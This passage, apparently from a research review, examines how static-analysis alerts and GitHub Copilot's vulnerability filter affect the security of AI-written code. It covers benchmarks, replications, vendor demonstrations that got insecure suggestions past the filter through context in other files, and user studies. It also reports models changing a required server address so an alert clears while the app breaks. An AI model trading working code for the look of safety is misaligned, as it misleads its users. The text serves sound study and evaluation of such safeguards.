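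None of the methods significantly improved either Qwen model on any benchmark. Steering raised the share of Qwen2.5-72B's RiskyPy programs that GPT-5.1 judged safe from 42.0% to 56.6%, but it lowered the share that worked from 82.6% to 62.6%. The share of programs that were both working and secure fell from 34.7% to 30.6%.

Results depended heavily on what the fix involved. One Semgrep rule flags code that should use a safer library for reading XML files, which usually means changing a line or two. Another flags `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code, and removing it often means redesigning that part of the program. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash fully solved the problem in 21 of 33 cases involving `eval` and broke none of the programs. Qwen2.5-72B solved 2 of 63 and broke 23.

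### An alert that contradicts the task

The Semgrep rule behind the losses on BaxBench flags servers that listen on `0.0.0.0`. Such servers accept connections from other machines, and a programmer may expose one by accident. BaxBench's instructions require this address because the benchmark runs each application in an isolated container and connects to it from outside.

Models that followed the alert usually changed the address to one that only the same machine can reach. The application then failed its functional tests, but it looked safer because the exploits could not reach it either.

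Lunghi and colleagues found 83 cases in which this rule interrupted Steering and the model's original program had worked. In 79 of them, the models removed the required address, although they had been told to put the task first. FDSP did more damage, leaving none of the Qwen models' applications working and only 2.4% of those from DeepSeek-V4.1-flash.

Steering cut the share of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's applications that worked from 65.9% to 48.0%, and about 40% of the working ones were insecure both before and after. The share of all its applications that the exploits could attack fell from 32.1% to 22.2%, so a study that measured only successful attacks would have reported a clear but misleading improvement.

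The models did not follow every alert. Another rule flags programs that fetch a user-supplied web address, which many RiskyPy tasks require. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash kept the flagged behaviour in 53.4% of those cases. Lunghi and colleagues conclude that an assistant should remove alerts that conflict with the task before the model receives them, because telling the model to ignore them is not reliable enough.

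### Fewer alerts without more secure code

The study also shows how much the choice of oracle matters when an analyser guides the model. On RiskyPy, the researchers compared each of four methods against no intervention for three models, making 12 comparisons. The methods were Comment, Steering, FDSP with Bandit, and FDSP with Semgrep.

When success was defined as working code that neither analyser flagged, all 12 comparisons showed a significant improvement, of 12.3 to 48.4 percentage points. Only two comparisons improved significantly when GPT-5.1, rather than the analysers, judged whether the working code was secure. Both were for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, which gained 11.9 points with Steering and 13.7 with the Bandit version of FDSP.

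With only 73 tasks, the study could have missed smaller gains, but the estimates for the two Qwen models show little sign of any. Of the eight estimates, six were losses, one was zero, and one was a gain of half a point.

Broken programs are one reason for the gap. The Semgrep version of FDSP cut the share of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B programs with an alert from 74.0% to 1.4%, but 52% of the programs then had no alert and did not work. A program can also still have a flaw after the alert is gone. With Steering on RiskyPy, this happened in roughly one in ten cases where a rule had interrupted the model. Some of these programs may have had a second flaw that the analyser never reported.

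Chenail-Larcher and colleagues found a similar loss of working code with two smaller models. When they asked the models to repair any program that Bandit flagged, the share of programs that worked fell from 57.4% to 29.7% for Qwen3-4B and from 72.3% to 37.6% for Seed-Coder-8B. The share that worked and had no Bandit alert rose from 3.0% to 17.8% for Qwen3-4B and from 2.0% to 25.7% for Seed-Coder-8B. The researchers did not use an independent oracle to check whether those programs were secure, and the later results for RiskyPy give reason to doubt that all of them were.

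### Warnings while the model is reasoning

*SecReason*, described earlier, inserts its warnings into a model's reasoning while the code is still a draft. The researchers tested this on Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, using tasks from CWEval and SecCodeBench. They selected tasks on which the model had written working but insecure code at least once in five attempts, so the starting rates are much worse than in ordinary use. They scored every answer with functional and security tests. The table combines the results from both benchmarks.

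| Model | Method | Working and secure | Working but insecure | Not working |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.6-35B | No intervention | 12.6% | 79.5% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Warnings, official rules | 27.7% | 56.9% | 15.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Security prompt, no rules | 61.8% | 20.5% | 17.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Warnings, tailored rules | 80.5% | 2.1% | 17.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | No intervention | 6.9% | 90.4% | 2.7% |
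| Gemma-4-26B | Warnings, official rules | 23.2% | 63.7% | 13.1% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Security prompt, no rules | 58.9% | 28.5% | 12.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Warnings, tailored rules | 88.3% | 0.5% | 11.2% |

The results with tailored rules are a best case, because an AI agent wrote those rules from the same two models' answers to the same tasks. On tasks the agent had not used, rules made this way caught only 7% of the insecure programs. The test does show that these models can usually fix a flaw when given an accurate warning about it.

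Semgrep's official rules triggered no warning for most insecure answers, missing 180 of 222 from Qwen3.6-35B and 212 of 239 from Gemma-4-26B. Detection was the main weakness, as it was for the blocking filters.

A simple prompt did much better than the official rules. It told the model that the code would run in production under strict security requirements, and asked it to check its draft for weaknesses before finishing. The researchers read the reasoning behind the 187 answers that were still insecure and found that in 72% of them, the model had identified the vulnerability but either decided that a fix was unnecessary or fixed the problem only partly.

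*SecReason* also directly tests false alarms. The researchers took 15 tasks that both models always solved securely and wrote faulty rules that matched harmless code. One rule flagged every use of Python's hashing library in a task that asked for a hash.

False alarms that arrived after the model had finished raised the share of programs that failed from 5.3% to as much as 14.7% for Qwen3.6-35B and from zero to as much as 10.7% for Gemma-4-26B. With warnings inside the reasoning, neither model's failure rate rose by more than 4 percentage points.

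In a sample of runs with the false warning inside the reasoning, the models openly rejected it 45% of the time. When the warning came afterwards as a new request, they accepted it 75% of the time and tried to remove code that had nothing wrong with it.

This may help explain why the models in Lunghi and colleagues' study gave up the network address so readily. Steering adds its alert to the user's message, where a model is likely to treat it as an instruction. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive. It also offers little help for completion at the cursor, where the model has no time to reason and the developer loses the suggestion if a blocking filter raises a false alarm.

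## GitHub Copilot before and after its filter

Researchers could run most of the filters discussed so far, or estimate their effect from published error rates. GitHub Copilot's filter is harder to assess because outsiders can see only the suggestions that reach the editor, not what the model wrote before the filter acted.

### The February 2023 update

On 14 February 2023, GitHub announced several changes to Copilot. A newer version of Codex generated the suggestions, using fill-in-the-middle. A small model in the VS Code extension used signals, such as whether the developer had accepted the last suggestion, to avoid showing unwanted ones. The remaining change was the vulnerability filter.

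According to GitHub, the filter used language models to approximate a static analyser and could recognise insecure patterns even in unfinished code. It would block insecure suggestions in real time and replace them with alternatives. GitHub said it targeted the most common vulnerable patterns, including hard-coded credentials, SQL injection and path injection (also called path traversal). The approach resembles that of Microsoft's DeepDevVuln, but GitHub's announcement does not name the model behind the filter.

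GitHub reported that the small client-side model had cut unwanted suggestions by 4.5%, and that Copilot now wrote an average of 46% of its users' code, up from 27% in June 2022. But it gave no recall, false positive rate or count of blocked suggestions for the filter. Outsiders have therefore had to compare Copilot's output before and after the update, or try to get insecure suggestions past the filter.

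### The 2021 benchmark on a newer Copilot

Majdinasab and colleagues made the only published before-and-after comparison that covers the three named weaknesses in any detail. They tested Copilot 1.77.9225 on the 29 Python scenarios from the benchmark by Pearce and colleagues, which cover 12 types of weakness. In their discussion, they treat the filter as active in that version.

Copilot returned a different number of solutions each time, regardless of the setting, so the team made repeated requests and collected up to 55 suggestions per scenario. They discarded suggestions with syntax errors and removed duplicates. CodeQL checked most of the remaining programs, and two of the researchers judged the other 141 by hand. They cross-checked 20 of those and agreed on 18.

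In the original study, 209 of 572 Python programs (36.54%) were vulnerable, compared with 112 of 411 (27.25%) in the replication. These totals come from the paper's scenario-by-scenario results. Some figures in its text differ slightly, such as a fall from 35.35% to 25.06%.

The first suggestion improved more. It was vulnerable in 11 of the 29 scenarios in the original study and in 5 of 29 in the replication.

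Majdinasab and colleagues suggest the new filter as a possible cause and say the results for hard-coded credentials reflect it. They also stress that Copilot still wrote vulnerable code for simple tasks involving the weaknesses GitHub had named.

### Named weaknesses compared with the rest

If the filter caused the improvement, the three weaknesses that GitHub named should have improved more than the other nine. Majdinasab and colleagues did not make that comparison, but it can be calculated from their results for each scenario:

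| Weakness | Vulnerable in the original study | Vulnerable in the replication |
|---|---:|---:|
| SQL injection | 33 of 57 (57.9%) | 23 of 52 (44.2%) |
| Path traversal | 12 of 30 (40.0%) | 3 of 25 (12.0%) |
| Hard-coded credentials | 13 of 66 (19.7%) | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| All three named weaknesses | 58 of 153 (37.9%) | 26 of 124 (21.0%) |
| The nine other weaknesses | 151 of 419 (36.0%) | 86 of 287 (30.0%) |

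The share of vulnerable programs fell by 17 percentage points for the named weaknesses and by 6 for the others. A working filter would produce this pattern, and the size of the larger drop is also plausible, since a filter with DeepDevVuln's offline error rates would cut a vulnerable share of 37.9% to about 19%.

First suggestions show a similar pattern. For the named weaknesses, the first suggestion was vulnerable in 4 of 8 scenarios before the filter and in none after it. For the other weaknesses, the count fell from 7 of 21 scenarios to 5. Eight scenarios are very few, though. If each first suggestion in the replication had been a random pick from the programs for that scenario, all eight would have been secure about 14% of the time.

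The results for individual scenarios weaken the case further. Pearce and colleagues had written their own CodeQL queries for hard-coded credentials and for a path traversal scenario about unpacking an archive. Those queries no longer ran on the newer version of CodeQL, so Majdinasab and colleagues substituted others. The substitutes found no vulnerable programs in any of the four scenarios where they were used. Copilot may have stopped writing the flaws, or the new queries may have been worse at finding them. Majdinasab and colleagues give the change of CodeQL version as one reason for the result on credentials.

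Without those four scenarios, the vulnerable share for the named weaknesses falls from 38 of 80 (47.5%) to 26 of 71 (36.6%). All of that improvement comes from one SQL injection task, which asks Copilot to unsubscribe an email address if it is in the database. The vulnerable count for that task fell from 8 of 12 to 0 of 16. Across the other three scenarios, the vulnerable share rose slightly, from 44% to 47%.

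Even the unsubscribe result is uncertain, because the rate of vulnerable completions for this task evidently varied a great deal before there was any filter. Pearce and colleagues used what appears to be the same task in their separate experiment on the wording of prompts, and only 6 of 25 completions were vulnerable.

Copilot did clearly worse after the filter on one SQL injection scenario, which asks for code that records a stock purchase from a web form. Vulnerable suggestions rose from 12 of 25 to 19 of 27. In the example that Majdinasab and colleagues print, Copilot inserts the form's contents directly into the database command. This is one of the most recognisable forms of SQL injection, and a filter that approximates a static analyser ought to catch it.

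The replication appears to contain a copying error that understates the fall in vulnerable programs. For hard-coded credentials, it lists 13 vulnerable programs out of 66 in the original study, but Pearce and colleagues' own results add up to 23 of 65. The discrepancy is in the third credentials scenario, where the replication's table lists 1 vulnerable program out of 22 but its text gives the share as roughly half. With the original figures, the starting share for the named weaknesses would be 44.7% instead of 37.9%, and the fall would be correspondingly larger, though it would still depend heavily on the substituted queries.

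### Why the comparison cannot isolate the filter

Comparing named with unnamed weaknesses shows the filter's effect only if both groups would have changed by similar amounts without it. That is hard to believe, because the unnamed weaknesses changed by very different amounts from one another.

Insufficiently protected credentials (CWE-522), which here mostly means storing passwords with weak hashing, fell from 40 of 61 programs to 3 of 46. GitHub had not named this weakness. Some of the fall may come from more lenient marking, because Majdinasab and colleagues did not consider the strength of the hashing algorithm, whereas many of the cases counted in the original study involved weak algorithms. But they also report that the first suggestions used more secure hashing than before, so some of the improvement is probably real.

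By contrast, deserialisation of untrusted data (CWE-502) became more common, rising from 20 of 68 programs to 35 of 57. In these scenarios, Copilot has to write code that reads a data file sent by a visitor, and reading it carelessly can let the visitor run code on the server.

The vulnerable share therefore fell by 59 percentage points for one unnamed weakness and rose by 32 for another, so a fall of 17 points across the three named weaknesses is unremarkable. The result for the comparison group also depends on which weaknesses it includes. Without CWE-522, the vulnerable share for the other eight rises from 31.0% to 34.4%, which makes the named weaknesses look better. Some of the comparison group may also have been filtered, since GitHub said only that the filter's targets "included" the three it named.

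Too many other things changed between the two studies to isolate the filter's effect. Copilot had a new model that could use the code after the cursor. The studies also used different versions of CodeQL, first 2.5.7 and then 2.12.4, and a newer version can find flaws that an older one missed or miss flaws that the older one found.

The method of removing duplicates also changed, which can affect the measured share of insecure programs. Pearce and colleagues compared the programs' tokens, so two programs that differed only in a variable name both counted. Majdinasab and colleagues compared the programs' structure and kept only one of such a pair. If Copilot writes ten secure programs that differ only in their variable names and ten insecure ones with different structures, the first method keeps all 20, half of them insecure. The second keeps 11, of which ten are insecure. If the insecure programs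 were the repetitive ones, the second method would instead lower the insecure share.

Partly for this reason, the number of programs per scenario also changed. One scenario went from 25 programs to 1 and another from 10 to 32, so the overall percentages weight the scenarios differently in the two studies. If every scenario counts equally, the vulnerable share fell from 45% to 16% for the named weaknesses and from 38% to 23% for the others. The drop is still larger for the named weaknesses, but without the four scenarios with substituted queries it is only about 18 points, compared with 15 for the others.

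The most serious gap is that nobody recorded what the 2023 model wrote before the filter acted. A proper test would run the model on the same prompts with the filter on and off, or save each suggestion along with whether the filter flagged it. Only GitHub can do this, and it could do so easily. It is also unclear whether the filter covered the list of alternative solutions that the researchers collected, since neither the announcement nor the paper states that it did.

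If it did, the replication shows at least that the filter missed some of the code it was built to catch, because 26 of the surviving programs had one of the three named weaknesses.

### Two demonstrations by companies with something to sell

In November 2023, Codeium, which made a rival coding assistant, tried to get insecure suggestions past Copilot's filter. It recorded one video for each weakness that GitHub had named, and Copilot displayed the insecure code each time. The article reporting the test, *GitHub Copilot’s Security Filters Don’t Work* (2023), is now on the website of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin.

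In the first video, Copilot suggests a database query vulnerable to SQL injection. In the second, it suggests code that would let a request beginning with `../../../` reach files outside the intended folder. For the third, Codeium put a random key in a file open in another tab, then got Copilot to suggest the same key in a new file.

Codeium's three video demonstrations show that the filter did not block every obvious case, but GitHub had never promised that it would. They give very little evidence of how often the filter failed. A filter that caught half of all insecure suggestions would miss three in a row one time in eight, and that calculation assumes a random sample. Codeium chose which examples to publish and does not say how many it tried. Without a count of blocked suggestions, the videos also cannot show whether the filter made Copilot any safer.

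The test of hard-coded credentials only partly matches GitHub's claim. GitHub had explained that the model can imitate its training data and make up strings that look like keys or passwords, and that displaying them in code is an unsafe pattern whether or not they are real. A key written into the program is a hard-coded credential wherever it came from, so a filter that looked only at the suggestion should have been able to flag Codeium's example. But the videos' main finding is that Copilot can copy a developer's own secret from one file to another. That problem comes from what the assistant puts in its prompt, and GitHub had not said the filter would solve it. A random string may also be harder to recognise as a credential than a password in a database connection.

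Cognition acknowledges in the article that Codeium's own assistant did not do much better and that Codeium did not claim to filter out such code. It recommends conventional scanners instead.

Snyk, which sells such scanners, published a similar demonstration three months later in *Copilot amplifies insecure codebases by replicating vulnerabilities in your projects* (Degges, 2024). TechTarget's *GitHub Copilot replicating vulnerabilities, insecure code* reports that Snyk's researchers asked Copilot for an SQL query and got a good one. When they added a vulnerable query to a neighbouring tab and repeated the request, Copilot copied the flaw.

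This is a better experiment than Codeium's because only the neighbouring file changed, although it is still a single example. The result is consistent with Pearce and colleagues' 2021 finding that Copilot tends to continue the style of nearby database code. The new finding is that this happened with a named weakness, a year after the filter's launch.

GitHub's reply to TechTarget confirmed that the filter was in use. A spokesperson described it in nearly the same words as the original announcement, listed the same three weaknesses and added that Copilot may sometimes suggest insecure code. (TechTarget's article says that the filter had launched the previous week, which is a year out.)

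### How GitHub has described the filter since

GitHub's public descriptions of the filter have become less specific over time. In February 2024, GitHub's product page listed a "security vulnerability filter" as a feature of Copilot Business, and the plan for individuals also included it. The page's FAQ still named hard-coded credentials, SQL injection and path injection, but it said the filters "either block or notify users". In its announcement, GitHub had promised to block insecure code and replace it. A notification leaves the insecure code on the screen for the developer to accept or reject, so a test that counted displayed code would score that as a failure.

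By July 2026, the main description of the filter was in GitHub's *Application card* for inline suggestions, which explains how the feature works and where it falls short. The card says that content filters detect and block suggestions containing harmful or offensive material "or insecure code". It does not name the security weaknesses the filter looks for or explain how it recognises them. The card covers both next edit suggestions and completion at the cursor, which suggests that the filter now applies to both.

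According to the same card, when the underlying model changes, GitHub tries to make the new model produce insecure output, compares the results with those of the version already in use, and has people review any results that are worse. GitHub does not publish the results. They might not show whether the filter reduces insecure suggestions, because GitHub runs the tests with the safety components switched on and so measures the product as a whole.

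GitHub does not treat an insecure suggestion as a security bug in Copilot. In November 2026, the rules of its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities, excluded the security of suggested code and included a warning that Copilot "doesn't test the code it suggests". People can still email reports of vulnerable patterns to the address GitHub first gave out in the 2023 announcement.

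GitHub's documentation suggests that the filter has remained in use through several generations of models. GitHub has still not published an error rate for it.

### Copilot's suggestions in 2026

No one appears to have repeated the 2021 benchmark on a recent version of Copilot. The closest study is the one by Lyu and colleagues on next edit suggestions. Its averages across four editors don't show how Copilot did on the weaknesses its filter was built for, so the table lists Copilot's own results on those weaknesses, with ten scenarios in each row.

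| What the developer had done | Flaw in the suggestion | Insecure cases |
|---|---|---:|
| Recently edited a query built by concatenation | SQL injection | 7 of 10 |
| Accepted several good suggestions for queries in a row | SQL injection | 8 of 10 |
| Typed a password into the code, then undone it | Hard-coded credentials | 10 of 10 |
| Looked at a configuration file with a secret in it | Exposed secret | 7 of 10 |
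| Worked on a project whose test code opened files unsafely | Path traversal | 10 of 10 |

The test in the fourth row is similar to Codeium's test with the key in another tab, and the result had not changed much. In the third row, Copilot put back a password the developer had just removed. Its record of recent edits includes text the developer has undone, and the model evidently does not treat undoing as a sign that the text is unwanted.

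As with the averages, these are not rates for everyday work. The scenarios are also all in Java, whereas the earlier comparison used Python.

Scenarios designed to provoke failures are useful for judging a filter, though, because they produce many insecure suggestions for it to catch. In each of two rows, all ten scenarios ended with insecure code. If the cases were independent, a filter that caught 14% of such suggestions would have had about a 5% chance of missing all 20. They were probably not fully independent, since the scenarios in each row follow one recipe, but each used a different project. On suggestions like these, the filter was probably doing very little or not running at all.

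Lyu and colleagues also studied the public parts of Copilot's editor code. They describe how Copilot gathers context, sends it to the model and turns the reply into an edit, and none of these steps includes a security check. The filter could still run on GitHub's servers, where outsiders cannot inspect it. Lyu and colleagues recommend that vendors assess every suggestion before displaying it.

On plain requests for encryption or hashing code, Copilot's suggestions were insecure in 5 of 10 scenarios, compared with 90% of runs for the open model Zeta. Lyu and colleagues attribute such differences to the better underlying models in commercial editors. Copilot's filter could have contributed, but weak cryptography was never on its published list of targeted vulnerabilities, and suggestions from Zed's editor were insecure in just as many scenarios.

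### Scans on code written by agents

GitHub's newer security work has gone mostly into agents, which submit finished changes for review. In October 2025, Copilot's agent began to check its own code, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (2025). It runs CodeQL on the new code, looks up newly added packages in a database of known vulnerabilities, searches for exposed keys and tokens, and runs Copilot's code review feature on the changes.

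If a check finds a problem, the agent tries to fix it before asking a person to review the work. According to GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools* (2026), the checks are free and on by default. The people who run a project can switch any of them off, for instance if CodeQL takes too long. In June 2026, GitHub extended the automatic security checks to other companies' agents that work on its platform, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex (*Security validation for third-party coding agents*, 2026).

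This design differs from the 2023 filter and is in several ways easier. The filter has to check fragments almost instantly, whereas an agent may work for many minutes and finishes with complete files, so it can run CodeQL rather than an approximation of it. The agent also tries to repair the problems it finds, so a false alarm doesn't necessarily make the developer lose the whole result.

CodeQL still misses some vulnerabilities, and an attempted repair can break working code, as happened in Lunghi and colleagues' tests. GitHub's guide to the agent's risks says the checks reduce the likelihood of introducing vulnerabilities but gives no figure. People must review and merge the agent's changes, and may catch what the scans missed.

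While they are still working, developers can also run a security review command, which GitHub (2026) added to the Copilot app in July 2026 after offering it in Copilot's command-line tool. An AI model examines the current changes and lists the highest-confidence problems, including injection flaws, path traversal and weak cryptography. Unlike the filter, the review runs only when the developer requests it.

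Code review is the only part of this newer system that has been independently tested, and it performed poorly. In *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, Amro and Alalfi (2025) tested the feature in early 2025, when it was still in public preview, on seven collections of deliberately vulnerable code with hundreds of documented flaws in total. Copilot made fewer than 20 comments, most of them about spelling or minor style issues.

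Copilot reviewed 1,011 files from WebGoat, a deliberately insecure web application used to teach programmers about security, and made one comment, about a typo. It made no comments on 878 files from a version of the network tool Wireshark with many known memory errors. It also made none in its first review of a JavaScript web service. When the researchers asked for a second review, it made seven, a few of them about passwords and unsafe input.

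GitHub has had nearly two years to improve the feature since then, and the models available to it are far stronger. Some of the tests were unlike normal use, because few developers submit a thousand files for review at once. The poor results on smaller tests are harder to explain. Amro and Alalfi included a nine-file example written to illustrate a single SQL injection, and Copilot reviewed four of the files and commented only on spelling.

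## Records from real use: editors, public repositories and user studies

Benchmark tasks tend to elicit mistakes, so they are a poor guide to how a detector performs in ordinary work. The fullest record of everyday use comes from Chan and colleagues, who put DeepDevVuln, their small classifier for unfinished code, into a VS Code extension with about 100,000 daily users. Researchers have also studied AI-written code on GitHub and watched developers work with assistants.

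### DeepDevVuln in a live editor

The extension sends developers' unfinished code to DeepDevVuln as they type. It is meant to alert them, not to withhold code. Chan and colleagues collected the roughly 6.7 million JavaScript snippets that the model received from November 2022 to January 2023 and ran CodeQL's JavaScript security queries on them. CodeQL flagged 1,284, or about one in 5,200. DeepDevVuln caught up to 90% of those while flagging about 1% of all snippets.

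Nobody had labelled the snippets, so the researchers could not measure precision, but their figures give a lower limit. One per cent of 6.7 million is about 67,000 flags, and 90% of 1,284 is about 1,160 confirmed flaws, so at least 1.7% of the flags were right. If all the others were false alarms, developers would have had to dismiss about 57 for every real flaw.

Many of the others may have been real flaws that CodeQL missed because the code was incomplete. Two simple queries that need little context produced over 58% of CodeQL's results. By contrast, more than 57% of DeepDevVuln's flags were for five kinds of flaw, including SQL injection, code injection and weak password hashing. CodeQL found each of these kinds in fewer than one snippet in a million, or at most six in the whole collection, so it provides almost no evidence about whether those flags were correct.

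The 1.7% is a lower bound only if CodeQL's flags were correct. Firouzi and Ghafari found that about two-thirds of CodeQL's flags were correct on complete Python programs written by GPT-4o. At that rate, the lower bound would be closer to 1.2%.

The 90% recall is probably too high for flaws in general, because it covers only those that CodeQL could find in fragments, and DeepDevVuln learned from CodeQL's results. DeepDevVuln's recall for SQL injection in the editor is unknown because CodeQL supplied so few test examples.

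The deployment is still evidence that a fast classifier can pick out risky code as people type. The flagged 1% of snippets contained 90% of CodeQL's findings, so findings were about 90 times as common there as in the whole collection.

Chan and colleagues write that the extension sent code after every keystroke, but 6.7 million snippets is less than one per daily user per day. Most typing must be missing, and the paper does not explain how. The snippets were also whatever code developers had in their editors, whether they had typed it or accepted it from an assistant, so the results don't show how well DeepDevVuln would filter AI suggestions.

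### The claimed reduction in vulnerabilities

Chan and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the extension made developers' code safer. In their introduction, they report an 80% reduction in the rate of vulnerabilities in code edited with the extension, and in their section on the deployment, they report an 89.64% reduction for JavaScript. They do not show how they calculated either figure or explain why the two differ.

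The higher figure may be DeepDevVuln's recall, the share of CodeQL's 1,284 findings that it also flagged. Flagging 1,151 of them would give that figure, 89.64%. This match isn't proof, because a percentage with two decimals would match some fraction of 1,284 by chance about one time in eight. But the rest of the paper supports this reading. It compares the model's flags with CodeQL's and doesn't report what developers did after a flag. Its conclusion lists the "vulnerability reduction rate" among the effects on developers to measure in future work.

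The tool's recall equals the reduction in flaws only if developers fix every flaw it catches and would otherwise have fixed none of them. If they fixed half, the reduction would be at most 45%. Some flaws in half-typed code would have disappeared without a warning, such as a temporary password that the developer replaces a minute later. Measuring the reduction would require comparing users who received warnings with similar users who did not, and Chan and colleagues report no such comparison.

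### AI-written code in public repositories

Code that developers have kept is closer to what ultimately matters. For *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2023), Fu, Liang and colleagues searched GitHub for Python and JavaScript files whose comments or project descriptions credited an AI assistant. The February 2025 version covers 733 code samples, 672 from Copilot and the rest from CodeWhisperer and Codeium.

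The researchers ran CodeQL on every file, along with Bandit for Python or ESLint for JavaScript, and removed false alarms by hand. They found weaknesses in 29.5% of the Python samples and 24.2% of the JavaScript samples, or 27.3% overall. The 200 affected samples had 628 weaknesses of 43 types:

| Weakness | Number | Share of all 628 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Insufficiently random values | 114 | 18.2% |
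| Code injection | 62 | 9.9% |
| Cross-site scripting | 60 | 9.6% |
| Operating system command injection | 39 | 6.2% |
| Path traversal | 29 | 4.6% |
| SQL injection | 27 | 4.3% |
| Hard-coded passwords and other credentials | 22 | 3.5% |

The first four rows show the most common types. The last three show the weaknesses GitHub named when it announced Copilot's filter, and together these make up only 12% of the total.

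These rates are not comparable with the share of individual suggestions that are insecure, because one file can contain many suggestions. The median file had 74 lines, and the sample with the most weaknesses (22) had 1,595 lines. Fu and colleagues counted whole files as AI-written when a project's description credited an assistant with all the code. Most of the projects were small and little known, and developers who label their AI-written code may differ from those who don't.

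The count also includes some problems that are mainly about quality, such as code that never runs. The most common weakness, predictable random numbers, is serious in a password-reset link but usually harmless in a game, and games account for about 16% of the Python files. The count may also be too low, because checking alerts by hand removes false alarms but does not recover flaws that the analysers missed.

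Even a perfect count of insecure code in repositories could not show what a filter had removed. Suppose a model writes 100 insecure suggestions. A filter blocks 60, developers reject 20, and 20 end up in the repository. Without a filter, more careful developers might reject 80 and leave the same number. The low share of SQL injection, path traversal and credentials in Fu and colleagues' data could mean that Copilot's filter was working, that developers caught these flaws, or that few of the projects used databases or passwords.

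Most of the samples date from 2022 and 2023. Comparing samples from before and after the filter's launch would not isolate the filter's effect, because Copilot's model changed at the same time.

Pull requests by coding agents show more clearly who wrote what. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) tracks Bandit's security warnings in such pull requests and whether maintainers merged the changes. This can help show what human reviewers let through, but the record includes only code that an agent submitted after any filter had acted.

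### Two early experiments that disagreed

Experiments can show how developers treat an assistant's code before it reaches a repository. The two best-known early experiments date from 2022, before Copilot had a filter. Both compared people with an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex to people without one.

Sandoval and colleagues had 58 students program a shopping list in C as a linked list, a type of data structure. Students with the AI assistant produced security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than those without it, according to *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026). Sandoval and colleagues concluded that the assistant did not introduce new security risks.

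Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They gave 47 students and professionals five security-related tasks in Python, JavaScript and C. Participants with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without it, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. According to *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026), the assisted group did worse on four of the five tasks.

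The tasks are a likelier explanation for the disagreement than the choice of model. Writing a linked list in C mainly tests whether a programmer handles memory correctly, while Perry and colleagues chose problems in which security was the main difficulty. The model probably doesn't explain the disagreement, since Perry and colleagues used the larger version of Codex and got the worse result. With about 50 people in each study, chance could also account for some of the difference.

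Neither comparison measures the share of insecure suggestions that developers catch. If the assisted group's code is less secure, the assistant may have made many insecure suggestions and developers caught most of them, or it may have made only a few and developers accepted them without checking.

### Newer trials with better models

Later studies have mostly found that assistants make little difference to security overall. Jost and colleagues recruited freelance developers to write the registration, login and link-management functions of a small Python web application, and told them all to pay attention to security. One group worked without AI, one used the free version of Google's Gemini and one used the paid version. After excluding people who had used the wrong tools, they had 159 participants, 138 of whom submitted working code.

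Out of a possible five points for security, the average was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. The differences were not statistically significant. The rates for single flaws are more informative about filters:

| Flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
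| Poor input validation | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |

Cross-site request forgery, in which another website sends requests in a logged-in user's name, usually results from a missing check. SQL injection and weak password hashing have recognisable patterns that a filter could look for, but they were already less common with Gemini. The flaws that remained in most programs were mainly missing protections, which are much harder for a filter to detect.

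Participants estimated that they adopted about 57% of Gemini's suggestions, but the study did not record which ones were insecure. More experienced programmers wrote more secure code, and several said they checked Gemini's answers against what they knew. Previous security experience did not help measurably.

*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) came closer to observing how developers check an assistant's work. In the study, 44 professional developers each did two Java tasks, one with Copilot (then running GPT-4o) and one without. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server, and the other was to let a program read a user's Gmail account through Google's login system. The researchers told participants in advance that security would be assessed, and recorded their screens.

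On the Gmail task, 20 of 22 developers wrote working code with Copilot, compared with 10 of 22 without it. But none of the programs that the researchers assessed was fully secure, with or without Copilot. On the connection task, 18 of 22 programs written with Copilot and 19 of 22 written without it used an outdated encryption standard or failed to specify one. None of the programs checked that the server's certificate matched the server's name.

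Only two of the 44 developers deliberately brought up security with Copilot. One asked it to review a working program, received several recommendations and ended the task without acting on them. The other began by telling Copilot to act as a security expert. Copilot still produced code that accepted any certificate, with a note to replace that part before real use. It fixed the problem when the developer asked it to double-check.

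A routine request for a review would have caught more flaws. When Mousavi and colleagues added such a request to the end of 38 saved sessions, Copilot corrected the encryption standard in 13 of 14 cases and added the missing name check in 42%. It did not mention three of the flaws in the Gmail programs, all of which were missing safeguards.

Developers rarely recognised that their code was insecure. They said so after 3 of the 44 tasks with Copilot and 8 of the 44 without it. The difference was in the same direction as Perry and colleagues' finding about overconfidence but was not statistically significant.

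### How often developers catch insecure suggestions

None of these experiments recorded each insecure suggestion and whether the developer accepted, corrected or rejected it. So there is no good estimate of how many insecure suggestions developers catch without a filter, though surveys suggest that few developers look for them systematically. Lyu and colleagues found that 81.1% of the developers in their user study had noticed security problems in next edit suggestions, but only 12.3% explicitly checked the security of suggested code. Another 32.0% said they skimmed suggestions or rarely examined them.

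Skimming code matters more if developers now leave security until review. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) studied three groups of professional engineers: those who learned to program before AI tools, those who adopted the tools in mid-career and those who used them from the start. Their attention to security moved from writing code to reviewing it. An engineer's group did not reliably predict how securely they worked.

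The type of assistant may also affect how many security flaws people catch. In *The AI tool can’t make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier experiment in which researchers had the assistants offer insecure code. Developers who used a tool to generate whole pieces of code were more likely to include the flaws than those who used code completion or no tool. Findings about chat assistants may therefore overstate how much insecure code people accept from code completion.

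### What developers do with a warning

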